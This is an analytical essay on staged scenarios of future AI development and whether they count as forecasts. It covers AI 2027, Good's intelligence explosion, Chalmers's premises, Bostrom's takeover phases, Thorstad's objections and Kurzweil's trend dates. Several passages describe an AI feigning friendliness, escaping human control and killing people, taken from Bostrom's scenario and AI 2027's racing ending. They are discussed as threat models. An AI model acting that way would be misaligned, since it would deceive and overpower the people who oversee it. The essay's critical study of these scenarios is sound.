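# Staged scenarios of future AI development and their status as forecasts

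## What a staged scenario is and what makes a statement a forecast

A scenario describes one way the future could go as a connected course of events. In a staged scenario, the writer divides that course into stages and claims that each stage makes the next possible or likely. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used the form since at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones. The usual stages today are AI that automates coding, then AI that automates AI research, then superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some writers offer the sequence as a prediction, others as an argument, a planning aid or a proposal.

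*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells such a story in dated periods. In mid-2025 the public meets its first AI agents, which can order a burrito but often make mistakes. In late 2025 a fictional company, OpenBrain, is building the largest datacentres in the world. By early 2026 its AI speeds up its work on algorithms by 50%, and in mid-2026 the Chinese government commits to a national AI effort. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, described the rest in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). During 2027 AI takes over coding and then research, and it reaches superintelligence about a year after automating coding. A committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down, and the story then splits into two endings. In one, the company races on, and AIs with goals of their own kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows a little,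 switches to a safer way of building AI, and produces AIs that do what people want.

The whole story is a scenario. Its stages are its periods and the levels of ability that mark its progress, such as automated coding. A forecast is narrower, since it is a statement about the future, with a stated or implied probability, that people can score against later events. The story's notes contain some forecasts, including one that agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, in mid-2025. A conditional forecast is a forecast of what will happen if a stated condition holds, and nobody can score it if the condition fails. Each of the two endings is conditional in this way because it follows from only one result of the committee's vote.

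Calling a scenario plausible means judging that it could happen and is coherent, which is a weaker claim than calling it probable. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek et al., 2013) calls for enough evidence to consider a scenario "occurrable". Both endings of AI 2027 can meet that standard, although at most one can be more likely than not.

### Predictive, explorative and normative scenarios

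The standard division sorts scenarios by the question their user wants answered. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) distinguishes predictive scenarios (what will happen?), explorative scenarios (what can happen?) and normative scenarios (how can we reach a given target?). A normative scenario therefore describes what should happen and how to get there.

One study can mix kinds of scenario, as Börjeson and colleagues point out, and AI 2027 does. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal is "predictive accuracy" and deny that they are recommending anything. But Lifland said on AXRP that the team wrote the slowdown ending partly to work out what success would look like, assuming success. That is an explorative question, and close to a normative one.

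Many specialists would not call a predictive text a scenario. The emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) are probably the most widely used of any. The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) distinguishes scenarios from projections by likelihood, which only projections may be given. Computing researchers also tend not to use scenarios for prediction. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 papers that used scenarios to think about new technologies and found five main purposes, which included anticipating risks and provoking ethical reflection but not working out which future is most likely.

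In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) collected 77 definitions from the literature on scenario planning and counted the words used in them. "Possible" occurs 26 times and "plausible" 19 times, while neither "probable" nor "likely" is among the most common terms. Their sample draws disproportionately on a school of planners that values plausibility, so the count overstates how much planners agree, but it fairly reflects the tradition that started with Herman Kahn.

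### Kahn at RAND and Wack at Shell

Kahn was a nuclear strategist at RAND, which was then the research arm of the US Air Force. He studied wars that had never happened, so he had no real cases to learn from and invented some. The word "scenario" came from the film business, which had replaced it with "screenplay". By one account that Spaniol and Rowland report, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it for Kahn's hypothetical stories. Kahn liked it because it emphasized making a story more than forecasting.

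Kahn and Anthony Wiener described the method in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, in a passage reprinted as Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*. They define a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation. Writing one, they argue, forces the analyst to deal with details that he could skip in an abstract treatment, and it reveals the branching points where a choice changes what happens next. Some critics found the stories divorced from reality, and Kahn and Wiener replied that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device". They also warned against considering only the most probable behaviour, because history is full of turns that most observers would have found implausible beforehand.

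Pierre Wack, an economist at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, knew Kahn's work and brought the method into business around 1970. At the time, Shell planned from forecasts. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls that his first attempt combined two obvious uncertainties in France, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether oil rules would be liberalised, into four scenarios that did not help with any decision. His team then asked what each oil-producing country wanted. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, and Iran's reserves would start to shrink, so both had reason to hold oil back and let the price rise. In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's top managers a family of scenarios in which oil supply broke down in 1975.

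The break came in the autumn of 1973, so the scenario's date was off by about two years. Wack instead judged the scenario by whether managers had changed what they were doing. The early result disappointed him, because no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on it.

Shell-style scenarios can contain forecasts, even though the purpose of the planning, as Harvard Business Review (2013) put it, "has never really been about predicting the future". By 1973 Wack and his colleagues were sure that the oil price would rise steeply, and unsure only when and how far. Wack called this a predetermined element, meaning an event that has already happened, or almost certainly will, and whose consequences are still to come. His example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows of the rain can expect the flood at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three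 or four days later, and at Benares two days after that. This sequence is both a staged scenario and a good forecast, because each stage follows from the one before with near certainty.

### The probability of a whole sequence

Few staged scenarios about technology have links as strong as the Ganges. The chain rule of probability gives the cost of weaker ones. The probability of a whole sequence is the probability of the first stage times that of each later stage given all the earlier ones:

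P(S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ given S₁) × … × P(Sₙ given S₁ to Sₙ₋₁)

If a scenario has ten stages, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If each stage is 90% likely, the probability rises to about 35%. For the whole sequence to be as likely as not, each stage would have to be about 93% likely.

Each stage's probability must be conditional on all the earlier stages, or multiplying them can give the wrong answer. Suppose two stages each have a 50% chance when taken alone, but the second is certain to follow the first. The probability of both is 50%, but multiplying the two standalone probabilities gives 25%. Having more stages doesn't by itself make a scenario less likely. If a writer splits an 80% stage into two equally likely parts without adding a claim, the first part has a probability of about 89%,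 as does the second given the first, and their product is still 80%. Adding specific claims, such as a named country, a particular weapon or a month, does lower the probability.

Wack used this arithmetic against a scenario that many Shell managers took for granted, in which oil stays plentiful. His planners called it "three miracles". The first miracle was that explorers would find enough new oil everywhere at once. Shell's staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the reserves needed from it, but gave all of them together only a very small chance. If the provinces were independent, the chance that all would succeed would be 2.7% for three provinces and about 0.2% for five. The scenario depended on many things all happening, so the failure of any one would lead to some kind of disruption.

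An outcome can be likely even when a particular sequence leading to it is unlikely, because the outcome's probability includes every route to it. Suppose the ten-stage sequence above leads to an outcome that would still have a 60% chance of happening if the sequence failed at any point. The outcome's total probability is then 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.60, or about 64%. If that chance is only 5%, the total is about 15%. The total therefore depends mostly on the chance of reaching the outcome by other routes, which a single scenario doesn't describe.

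Lifland relied on this distinction in the AXRP interview. In the racing ending, the AIs kill most people with a biological weapon. He presented the weapon as one posited mechanism, but called the outcome "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything. He also did not insist on the particular goals the story gives its AIs, and recalled giving them a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%. This is a legitimate defence against the charge that the details are improbable, but anyone who claims that many mechanisms would lead to the same outcome has to argue for the others separately.

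A writer also cannot avoid the chain rule by choosing the most likely event at each step. Lifland gives the example of a startling event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. The most likely outcome each month is that no such event occurs, but the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%, so a story that always picks the most likely outcome is more likely than not to be wrong. He thought AI 2027 probably had too few surprises, but he recognized that any particular surprise is improbable and that critics would pick on it.

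### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

A forecaster has to settle four things in advance: the event, the date, the probability, and the rule for deciding whether the event happened.

A forecast needs to define its event because similar-sounding phrases can describe events whose predicted dates are decades apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116. Even a carefully defined event can be hard to verify. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, now forecasts a milestone called the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as an AI for which the leading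 company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so a judge would have to rely on some substitute measure.

Dates cause another kind of confusion, because a forecaster can summarize uncertainty about a date in more than one way. The modal date is the most likely one, while the median date has half the probability before it and half after. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years. The modal year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape, with a long tail of late dates that makes the median later than the mode.

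The 2027 in the title of AI 2027 was a mode, the single most likely year, and Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to their foreword saying that their medians were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for comparing the old mode with new medians. Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of 2028 for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches human experts across the board) when the scenario came out, and of December 2030 in January 2026. His median had therefore moved back by about two and a half years, but comparing the new median with the year in the title makes the change look like more than three.

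Many predictions don't include a probability. The OSWorld figure of 65% is a test score rather than a probability, and Kokotajlo and colleagues give no range for it. Readers can measure how far off the figure was, but they can't tell whether a result of 55% should have surprised the forecasters. A forecast with a stated probability is simple to score. One common method, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better.

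The rule for deciding whether a forecast came true must specify which evidence counts and who judges it. For a benchmark, it must name the version of the test and the systems that qualify. AI 2027 describes mid-2025 agents as struggling to get "widespread usage", but two honest readers could disagree about whether usage was widespread even if they looked at the same sales figures.

Even with all this in place, one result proves little, because an 80% forecast should fail one time in five. The real test is calibration, which means that the things a forecaster calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Measuring it takes many settled forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of them among the main weaknesses of forecasting about advanced AI. Staged scenarios can help a little, since their early stages can be checked soon. The later stages are harder to test. If a writer means stage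 seven only as a forecast of what follows stage six, and stage six never happens, stage seven can't be tested. Success with the early stages supports the later ones only to the extent that the same causes drive both, so a correct forecast of a benchmark score gives only slight support to a forecast of how a committee will vote.

Sarma and colleagues still want more conditional forecasts, because a government choosing between policies needs to know what would follow from each. But no one will ever be able to score the forecast for the policy the government rejects.

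### The jobs a stage can do

Whether scoring is the right test depends on what a stage is for. One example is the point at which AI can do all of a company's coding. In an argument, this stage is a premise. A critic can deny that AI will ever reach it or that the conclusion follows from it, and the date hardly matters. In a graph of some measure of ability over time, it is a point on a trend line, and a critic can question the measure or whether the trend will continue. In a calculation, it is assigned a number that depends on the earlier stages and is multiplied with theirs. In a story, it is an event that causes the next one.

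A planner can treat the same point as a milestone to watch for. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise any assumption of slow progress once AI systems can finish several-week software projects on their own, or once they have automated more than half of AI research. Such a milestone is useful whether or not anyone expects it to be reached. In a plan, a stage is a step that somebody ought to take. If nobody takes it, the plan has failed or gone unused, but no prediction was false.

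One text can use a stage in several of these ways, and support for one use does not carry over to the others. A smooth trend line that gives reason to expect automated coding by some year gives no reason to think that superintelligence will follow. A story in which every event has a believable cause may still be improbable, because it requires ten doubtful steps to all happen. Good's argument, AI 2027 and the other accounts discussed below rely on different uses, so for each we need to establish how it uses its stages and what evidence could then count against them.

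## Stages as steps of an argument: Good, Chalmers and Bostrom

### Good's argument

I. J. Good's 1965 argument takes up three sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), a long paper mostly about memory and meaning. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. Human intelligence would fall far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

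The early steps are hard to dispute because they follow from the definition. The word "unquestionably" marks a jump to the conclusion, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled out the steps in between. People built the first machine of this kind, so it is no better than the best machine people can build. But it is a better designer than they are, so it can build a better machine than they can, and therefore one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. If every machine uses this ability, each will be more intelligent than the one before.

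This does not yet amount to an explosion, because a series can rise at every step and never pass a fixed ceiling, as 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on never passes 2. In his three sentences, Good specifies neither the size of the steps nor how long they take.

Good gave a date separately from his argument. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* quotes him as calling it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. This is a forecast, with an event, a deadline and a probability above one half, and it failed. The failure does not refute the argument, because the date was not one of its premises. Other writers attached other dates to the same idea, which many of them call the singularity. Chalmers mentions Vernor Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 for greater-than-human intelligence, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of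 2021, which he later stopped endorsing.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers wanted anyone who rejects the conclusion to have to pick a premise to reject. In his terms, AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

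1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI+ will follow AI soon after.
3. Absent defeaters, AI++ will follow AI+ soon after.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

For the first premise, Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation, a simulation detailed enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will become able to emulate it, and that a working emulation would be AI. Some philosophers, including John Searle, reply that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

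He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a weakness in this argument. Even if intelligence evolves on hardly any planets, everyone who asks the question lives on one where it did, so our own existence is weak evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce. In his reply to 26 commentaries, which is also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers accepted that evolution should play only a secondary role in the argument.

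The second premise depends on whether people reach AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If they do, AI+ follows almost by definition. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because improving it may only make the copy of the brain more faithful. The best support for the first premise is therefore a poor route to the second. Chalmers answers that emulated researchers on fast hardware would help find another method, and that machine learning already looks extendible, since people can improve the algorithm and train for longer. This part of the argument has held up well, since today's leading systems come from machine learning.

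The third premise is a stricter form of Good's idea. In Chalmers's notation, AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is whoever built it, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is defined as one that AIₙ builds and that is more intelligent than AIₙ by at least δ. Chalmers reasons by mathematical induction, the rule that a claim holds for every number if it holds for the first and, whenever it holds for one number, also holds for the next. If there is AI+, AI₁ exists. If any AIₙ exists, it will build an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters. The series therefore continues, and enough increases of δ add up to AI++.

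Chalmers links each step to the next with what he calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one to attack. It only has to hold for some type of system that people can build, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence and each generation is 10% better than the last, 49 generations are enough. They would take about a century at two years each, or about 25 years at six months each. The claim that AI++ will come "soon after" AI+ therefore needs separate support, so Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the brain.

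Anyone who doubts that intelligence is a single measurable thing can restate the argument in terms of two abilities. The first must help produce systems that have more of it, as programming ability might if better programmers write programs that program even better. The second must be something people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and must rise along with the first.

### Defeaters and dates

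A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war would count, and so would a ban, or a decision by AI+ not to build its own successors. If designers try as hard as they can and find that they can't build anything better, no defeater has occurred, and a premise is false. Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument and wrote about it for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, took the term to cover anything that may get in the way. On that reading, which Chalmers's paper rules out, the conclusion would be nearly empty, because it would mean only that superintelligence will come unless something stops it.

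Still, the qualification weakens the conclusion considerably. As Jesse Prinz (2013) pointed out, the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters, and the argument includes no estimate of that. Someone who gave each premise a 90% probability, given the ones before it, and thought a defeater 40% likely would give AI++ about a 44% chance by this route. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of motivation or active prevention. When he raised prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would probably not try it, because a foreign power might then get there first.

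The argument's dates are also loose, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Prinz concluded that AI++ was not coming in the lifetime of anyone now alive, but this reads too much into the wording, since "within centuries" sets only a latest date and is compatible with next year. Separately from the argument, Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he gave it better than even odds before 2100. Events can't test the argument in the way they can test these estimates, so a critic has to show that a premise is false or poorly supported.

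### Bostrom's takeover scenario

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combines an argument of this kind with a story. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarizes the story in four phases:

- **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a seed AI, which becomes more and more useful for improving itself.
- **Recursive self-improvement.** The AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, an intelligence explosion follows, and the AI may acquire whatever powers it still lacks, such as hacking, persuasion and strategy.
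- **Covert preparation.** The AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and, if necessary, escapes from human control.
- **Overt implementation.** The AI carries out the plan in the open, perhaps killing people at the outset so that nobody can oppose it.

Skill at AI research comes early in this order because an AI that has it can build the skills it lacks. Secrecy comes before open action because people could still stop an AI that was not yet strong enough to win. These reasons explain the order in which a capable AI with hostile aims would probably act, but Bostrom needs other arguments to show that there will be such an AI. The explosion in the second phase depends on something like Chalmers's third premise. The pretence in the third depends on the AI wanting things that people would try to prevent. Bostrom argues for this separately, on the grounds that high intelligence is compatible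 with almost any final goal and that most goals give an agent reason to preserve itself and gather resources.

The killing has much weaker support. An AI that had already taken control might kill people, ignore them or lock them out of every decision, and the premises don't establish which. Bostrom makes a similar point when he says that a superintelligence's pursuit of resources and self-preservation may be predictable while its specific actions are not. An imagined stage like this one helps readers see what losing control could involve. If it turns out to be wrong, the writer can replace it without changing the rest of the argument. But anyone who denies a stage that follows from premises must also give up a premise. In Chalmers's argument, for example, anyone who denies that AI₁ would build AI₂ must, defeaters aside, reject the proportionality thesis.

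Some links in the story can be challenged even if the AI becomes extremely intelligent. The guide quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. Brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, but the animals with larger brains did not take over the planet. Davis suggested that a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but without a matching advantage in power.

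The third phase is also hard to test. If a hostile AI would pretend to be friendly, friendly behaviour is about as likely from a hostile AI as from a harmless one, so people could learn very little from it about which they have. They would need other evidence, such as from examining the system's internal workings.

Bostrom presents the four phases as a way a takeover might go, and gives them no dates and no joint probability. Brundage (2015) noted in a review that Bostrom says in the preface that he expects the book to contain many mistakes. The scenario is best read as an illustration of an argument, and the intelligence explosion is the part of that argument that most needs checking.

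### The same loop with different returns

Suppose human designers score 100 on some scale of ability, and the first AI to surpass them scores 10 points higher. It then builds a better successor, which builds another, and so on. The table shows each AI's score if each gain is 1.2 times the previous one, equal to it, or 0.8 times it.

| Improvements made | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
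| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 122 | 120 | 118 |
| 5 | 174 | 150 | 134 |
| 10 | 360 | 200 | 145 |
| 20 | 1,967 | 300 | 149 |
| Upper limit | none | none | 150 |

The AI improves itself in every column. With a ratio of 1.2 it eventually passes any level, while with 0.8 it never gets beyond 150, however many times it improves itself. After two improvements the columns are only four points apart, so an observer at that stage would have trouble telling which column described the world.

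The computer scientist Drew McDermott made this objection to Chalmers, saying that a series of ever smaller increases will reach a limit. Chalmers replied, correctly, that his definitions exclude such a series, because each system must exceed the last by at least δ. In the table δ is 10, and with a ratio of 0.8 the second gain is only 8, so AI₂ in his sense never exists. The premise therefore fails the first time anyone uses it, even though the machine is still improving itself, so showing that AI improves AI is not enough to establish the premise.

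Speeding up the improvements doesn't remove the ceiling. In Yudkowsky's 1996 version of the argument, computing speed doubles after two years, then after one year, then after six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If improvements came on that schedule but each gain was 0.8 times the previous one, the AI would approach 150 within four years and then stay there.

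Large gains are possible even if returns eventually diminish. If the ratio were 1.2 for the first ten improvements and 0.8 from then on, the score would level off at about 566, more than five times where it began. Whether that counts as superintelligence depends on what the scale measures. Chalmers accepts that the physical world imposes some limit, but he thinks it unlikely that evolution stopped close to it. He considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle. His own example is harsher than the table, with gains of 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, which would leave the final machine only about 21% better than its human makers.

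### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that Chalmers and Bostrom expect afterwards. He regards the prediction of sustained, accelerating growth over several orders of magnitude as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often stops. For example, a well-known model from 1960 implied that the human population would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations now projects that it will level off at around 11 billion.

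Thorstad expects the same of AI mainly because good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones are gone. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip, but their research productivity fell by a factor of 18. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problem itself, regardless of who is working on it.

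This is good evidence that each unit of effort will achieve less, but the ratio in the table also depends on the amount of effort. Suppose each improvement doubles the available research effort because better AI does more of the work. If a unit of effort then achieves 60% of what it did before, the next gain is 1.2 times the last. If it achieves 40%, the next gain is 0.8 times the last. Productivity falls steeply in both cases, but progress levels off only in the second. The history of chips is consistent with either side's view. The doublings continued for decades because companies kept adding money and people, and Thorstad doubts that anyone can keep doing so. The two sides disagree about whether AI can add effort faster than the problems get harder.

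Another objection is that bottlenecks would limit how much AI could speed up progress. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast but the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. New hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these would speed up together. This is a reason to doubt that takeoff (the period between AI that can automate AI research and superintelligence) would last only days or weeks. It's less of a problem for slower takeoffs, since a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of research into one.

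He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Chips in 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains. But whether gains are linear depends on the measure. The Elo ratings used in chess and Go are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, list this measurement problem first among the objections that the computer scientist Toby Walsh raised against the singularity. The problem affects critics and advocates alike, because changing the scale can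 make an explosion disappear or appear. Chalmers saw this and required a measure that fits our intuitive sense of intelligence, but that sense is vague enough to leave the dispute open.

Walsh also objects that a dog that thought faster would still never beat a decent human at chess. Everitt and colleagues answer with work by Kaj Sotala suggesting that powerful mental representations might let an AI surpass people in the quality of its thinking as well as the speed. They use speed to answer a different objection, that intelligence may have an upper limit. Bostrom argued that an AI might think up to a million times faster than a person, and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. An AI that fast would be very hard to control even if its intelligence had stopped rising.

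Thorstad's criticism is strongest when he examines the arguments for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Turing was only somewhat better at design, yet he could design a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that returns would stay high through dozens of generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't connect intelligence with design ability, as the thesis requires.

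Bostrom's support is more detailed. He treats the rate of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for the next unit of improvement. Suppose AI systems have been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Recalcitrance must then have halved with each doubling. Once the AI supplies the effort, a system with twice the capacity applies twice the effort to a task that is half as hard, so it improves four times as fast. On this model, capacity grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. But the chip figures show that effort did not stay constant, and without that assumption recalcitrance appears to have been rising. Thorstad's correction seems right, and it removes Bostrom's main historical reason for expecting such fast growth.

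Thorstad's arguments in *Against the singularity hypothesis* establish that the growth assumptions are undersupported, but they do not show that an explosion won't happen. He called the assumptions "implausible" in the abstract of the working paper (Thorstad 2022) and "undersupported" in the published abstract, though he still writes in the published text that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial. His arguments bear more heavily on Bostrom, who expects a takeoff of anywhere from minutes to years, than on Chalmers, who allows decades. Thorstad observes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. He considers this too slow for what most writers mean by an explosion, but it would be fast enough for Chalmers's third premise.

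### Acceleration in 2026

AI now does some of the work of improving AI, so part of the dispute can be addressed by measurement. The independent evaluator METR, which had access to internal data from the AI company Anthropic, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This is strong evidence that the loop exists, and against the view that AI could not contribute much to its own design.

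It reveals much less about the returns. If the first improvement in the 0.8 column takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, the AI gains 5 points a year at first, then 8, then 12.8. Progress speeds up by 60% at every step, even as the score approaches its ceiling of 150.

To estimate the ratio, researchers would have to measure how much a given amount of research effort achieves as the models improve, and how much extra effort each better model supplies. Some are trying, and Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List* includes an Epoch AI piece on whether the returns to software research point towards a singularity, and a model of the explosion in which readers can set their own parameters. Even a good estimate would be local in Thorstad's sense, because it would describe the returns at the levels of ability AI has reached so far, while the third premise is about far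 higher levels.

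## Stages taken from trend lines: Kurzweil and Aschenbrenner

A forecaster can get firmer dates than Good's and Chalmers's arguments provide by extending a trend. She picks a quantity that has grown steadily, such as the computing power a dollar buys, and extends its trend line. She then labels a level on the line, for example "human-level AI", and reads off the date. If the quantity grows by g orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, it reaches R times its present level in log₁₀(R)/g years. At one order of magnitude a year, a ten-thousandfold increase takes four years.

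Dates taken from trend lines look reliable when growth is fast, because a forecaster who sets the required level of computing ten times too low gets the date wrong by only a year. But the line shows only when a computer will perform a certain number of calculations per second. The forecaster has to decide on other grounds what that computer will be able to do, and therefore what to call the stage.

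The historian Henry Adams used this method in 1904, as Fisher and Severini (2025) describe in *Making AI Inevitable*. He took the rate at which coal extraction doubled as the pace of technology in general, and later extended the same law to thought. He expected progress to look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. But he had no measurements of thought comparable to the figures for coal output.

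### Kurzweil's epochs and dates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil developed the best-known version of the method. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) divides the history of the universe into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology and DNA, brains, technology, the merger of human technology with human intelligence, and an epoch in which "the universe wakes up". In the last epoch, intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganizes matter and energy for computation. Only the last two epochs are predictions, since the first four describe the past.

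Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" connects them. In *The Six Epochs*, the book's opening chapter, he describes it as an inherent acceleration in the rate of evolution, with technology continuing what biology began. Kurzweil (2010) makes a more definite claim about computers in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, arguing that the price-performance and capacity of any information technology grow exponentially and predictably, even through wars and recessions. Each particular technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then fast, then levelling off. As it levels off, researchers have more reason to look for a replacement, so transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. Kurzweil starts his curve with the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census, and he counts Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a chip, as only the fifth technology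 in the series.

This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks that the end of Moore's law must end the growth, but it requires a successor to arrive in time whenever a technology reaches its limits. As Karl Popper insisted, a trend is not a law, so the four past replacements make a timely successor likely but do not guarantee it.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that Kurzweil has repeatedly given 2029 as the date for AI that can do everything a person can, and 2045 for the Singularity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he reached the 2045 date. He expects $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, it adds 10²⁶ calculations per second every year, roughly his estimate for all human brains together. He expects the yearly addition to reach 10³⁵, a billion times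 as much, by the mid-2040s, and he places the Singularity at that point.

Every step but the last is extrapolation from hardware. The last step, as AI Impacts points out, is a guess about how much computation it would take to transform society. Kurzweil could as easily have chosen a million times the capacity of all human brains. On his curve that would make the date only about four years earlier, so the choice of number matters much less than whether raw computation produces a Singularity at all. Kurzweil used to say that people would multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045. The publisher's description of his sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, gives a millionfold increase, a thousand times smaller, by the same year.

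Hardware has also fallen behind Kurzweil's forecast. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023, but even Kurzweil's own data put the figure about a hundred times lower. Yet his date of 2029 for human-level AI looks far less eccentric now than it did in 2005. By mid-2026, Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis put the chance of such AI by 2030 at about 50%. AI companies made up for the hardware shortfall by spending much more on hardware and finding better algorithms. Kurzweil derived his date from a curve of computing power per dollar, which includes neither, so the date could prove right even though the hardware forecast behind it was wrong.

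### Where the milestones came from

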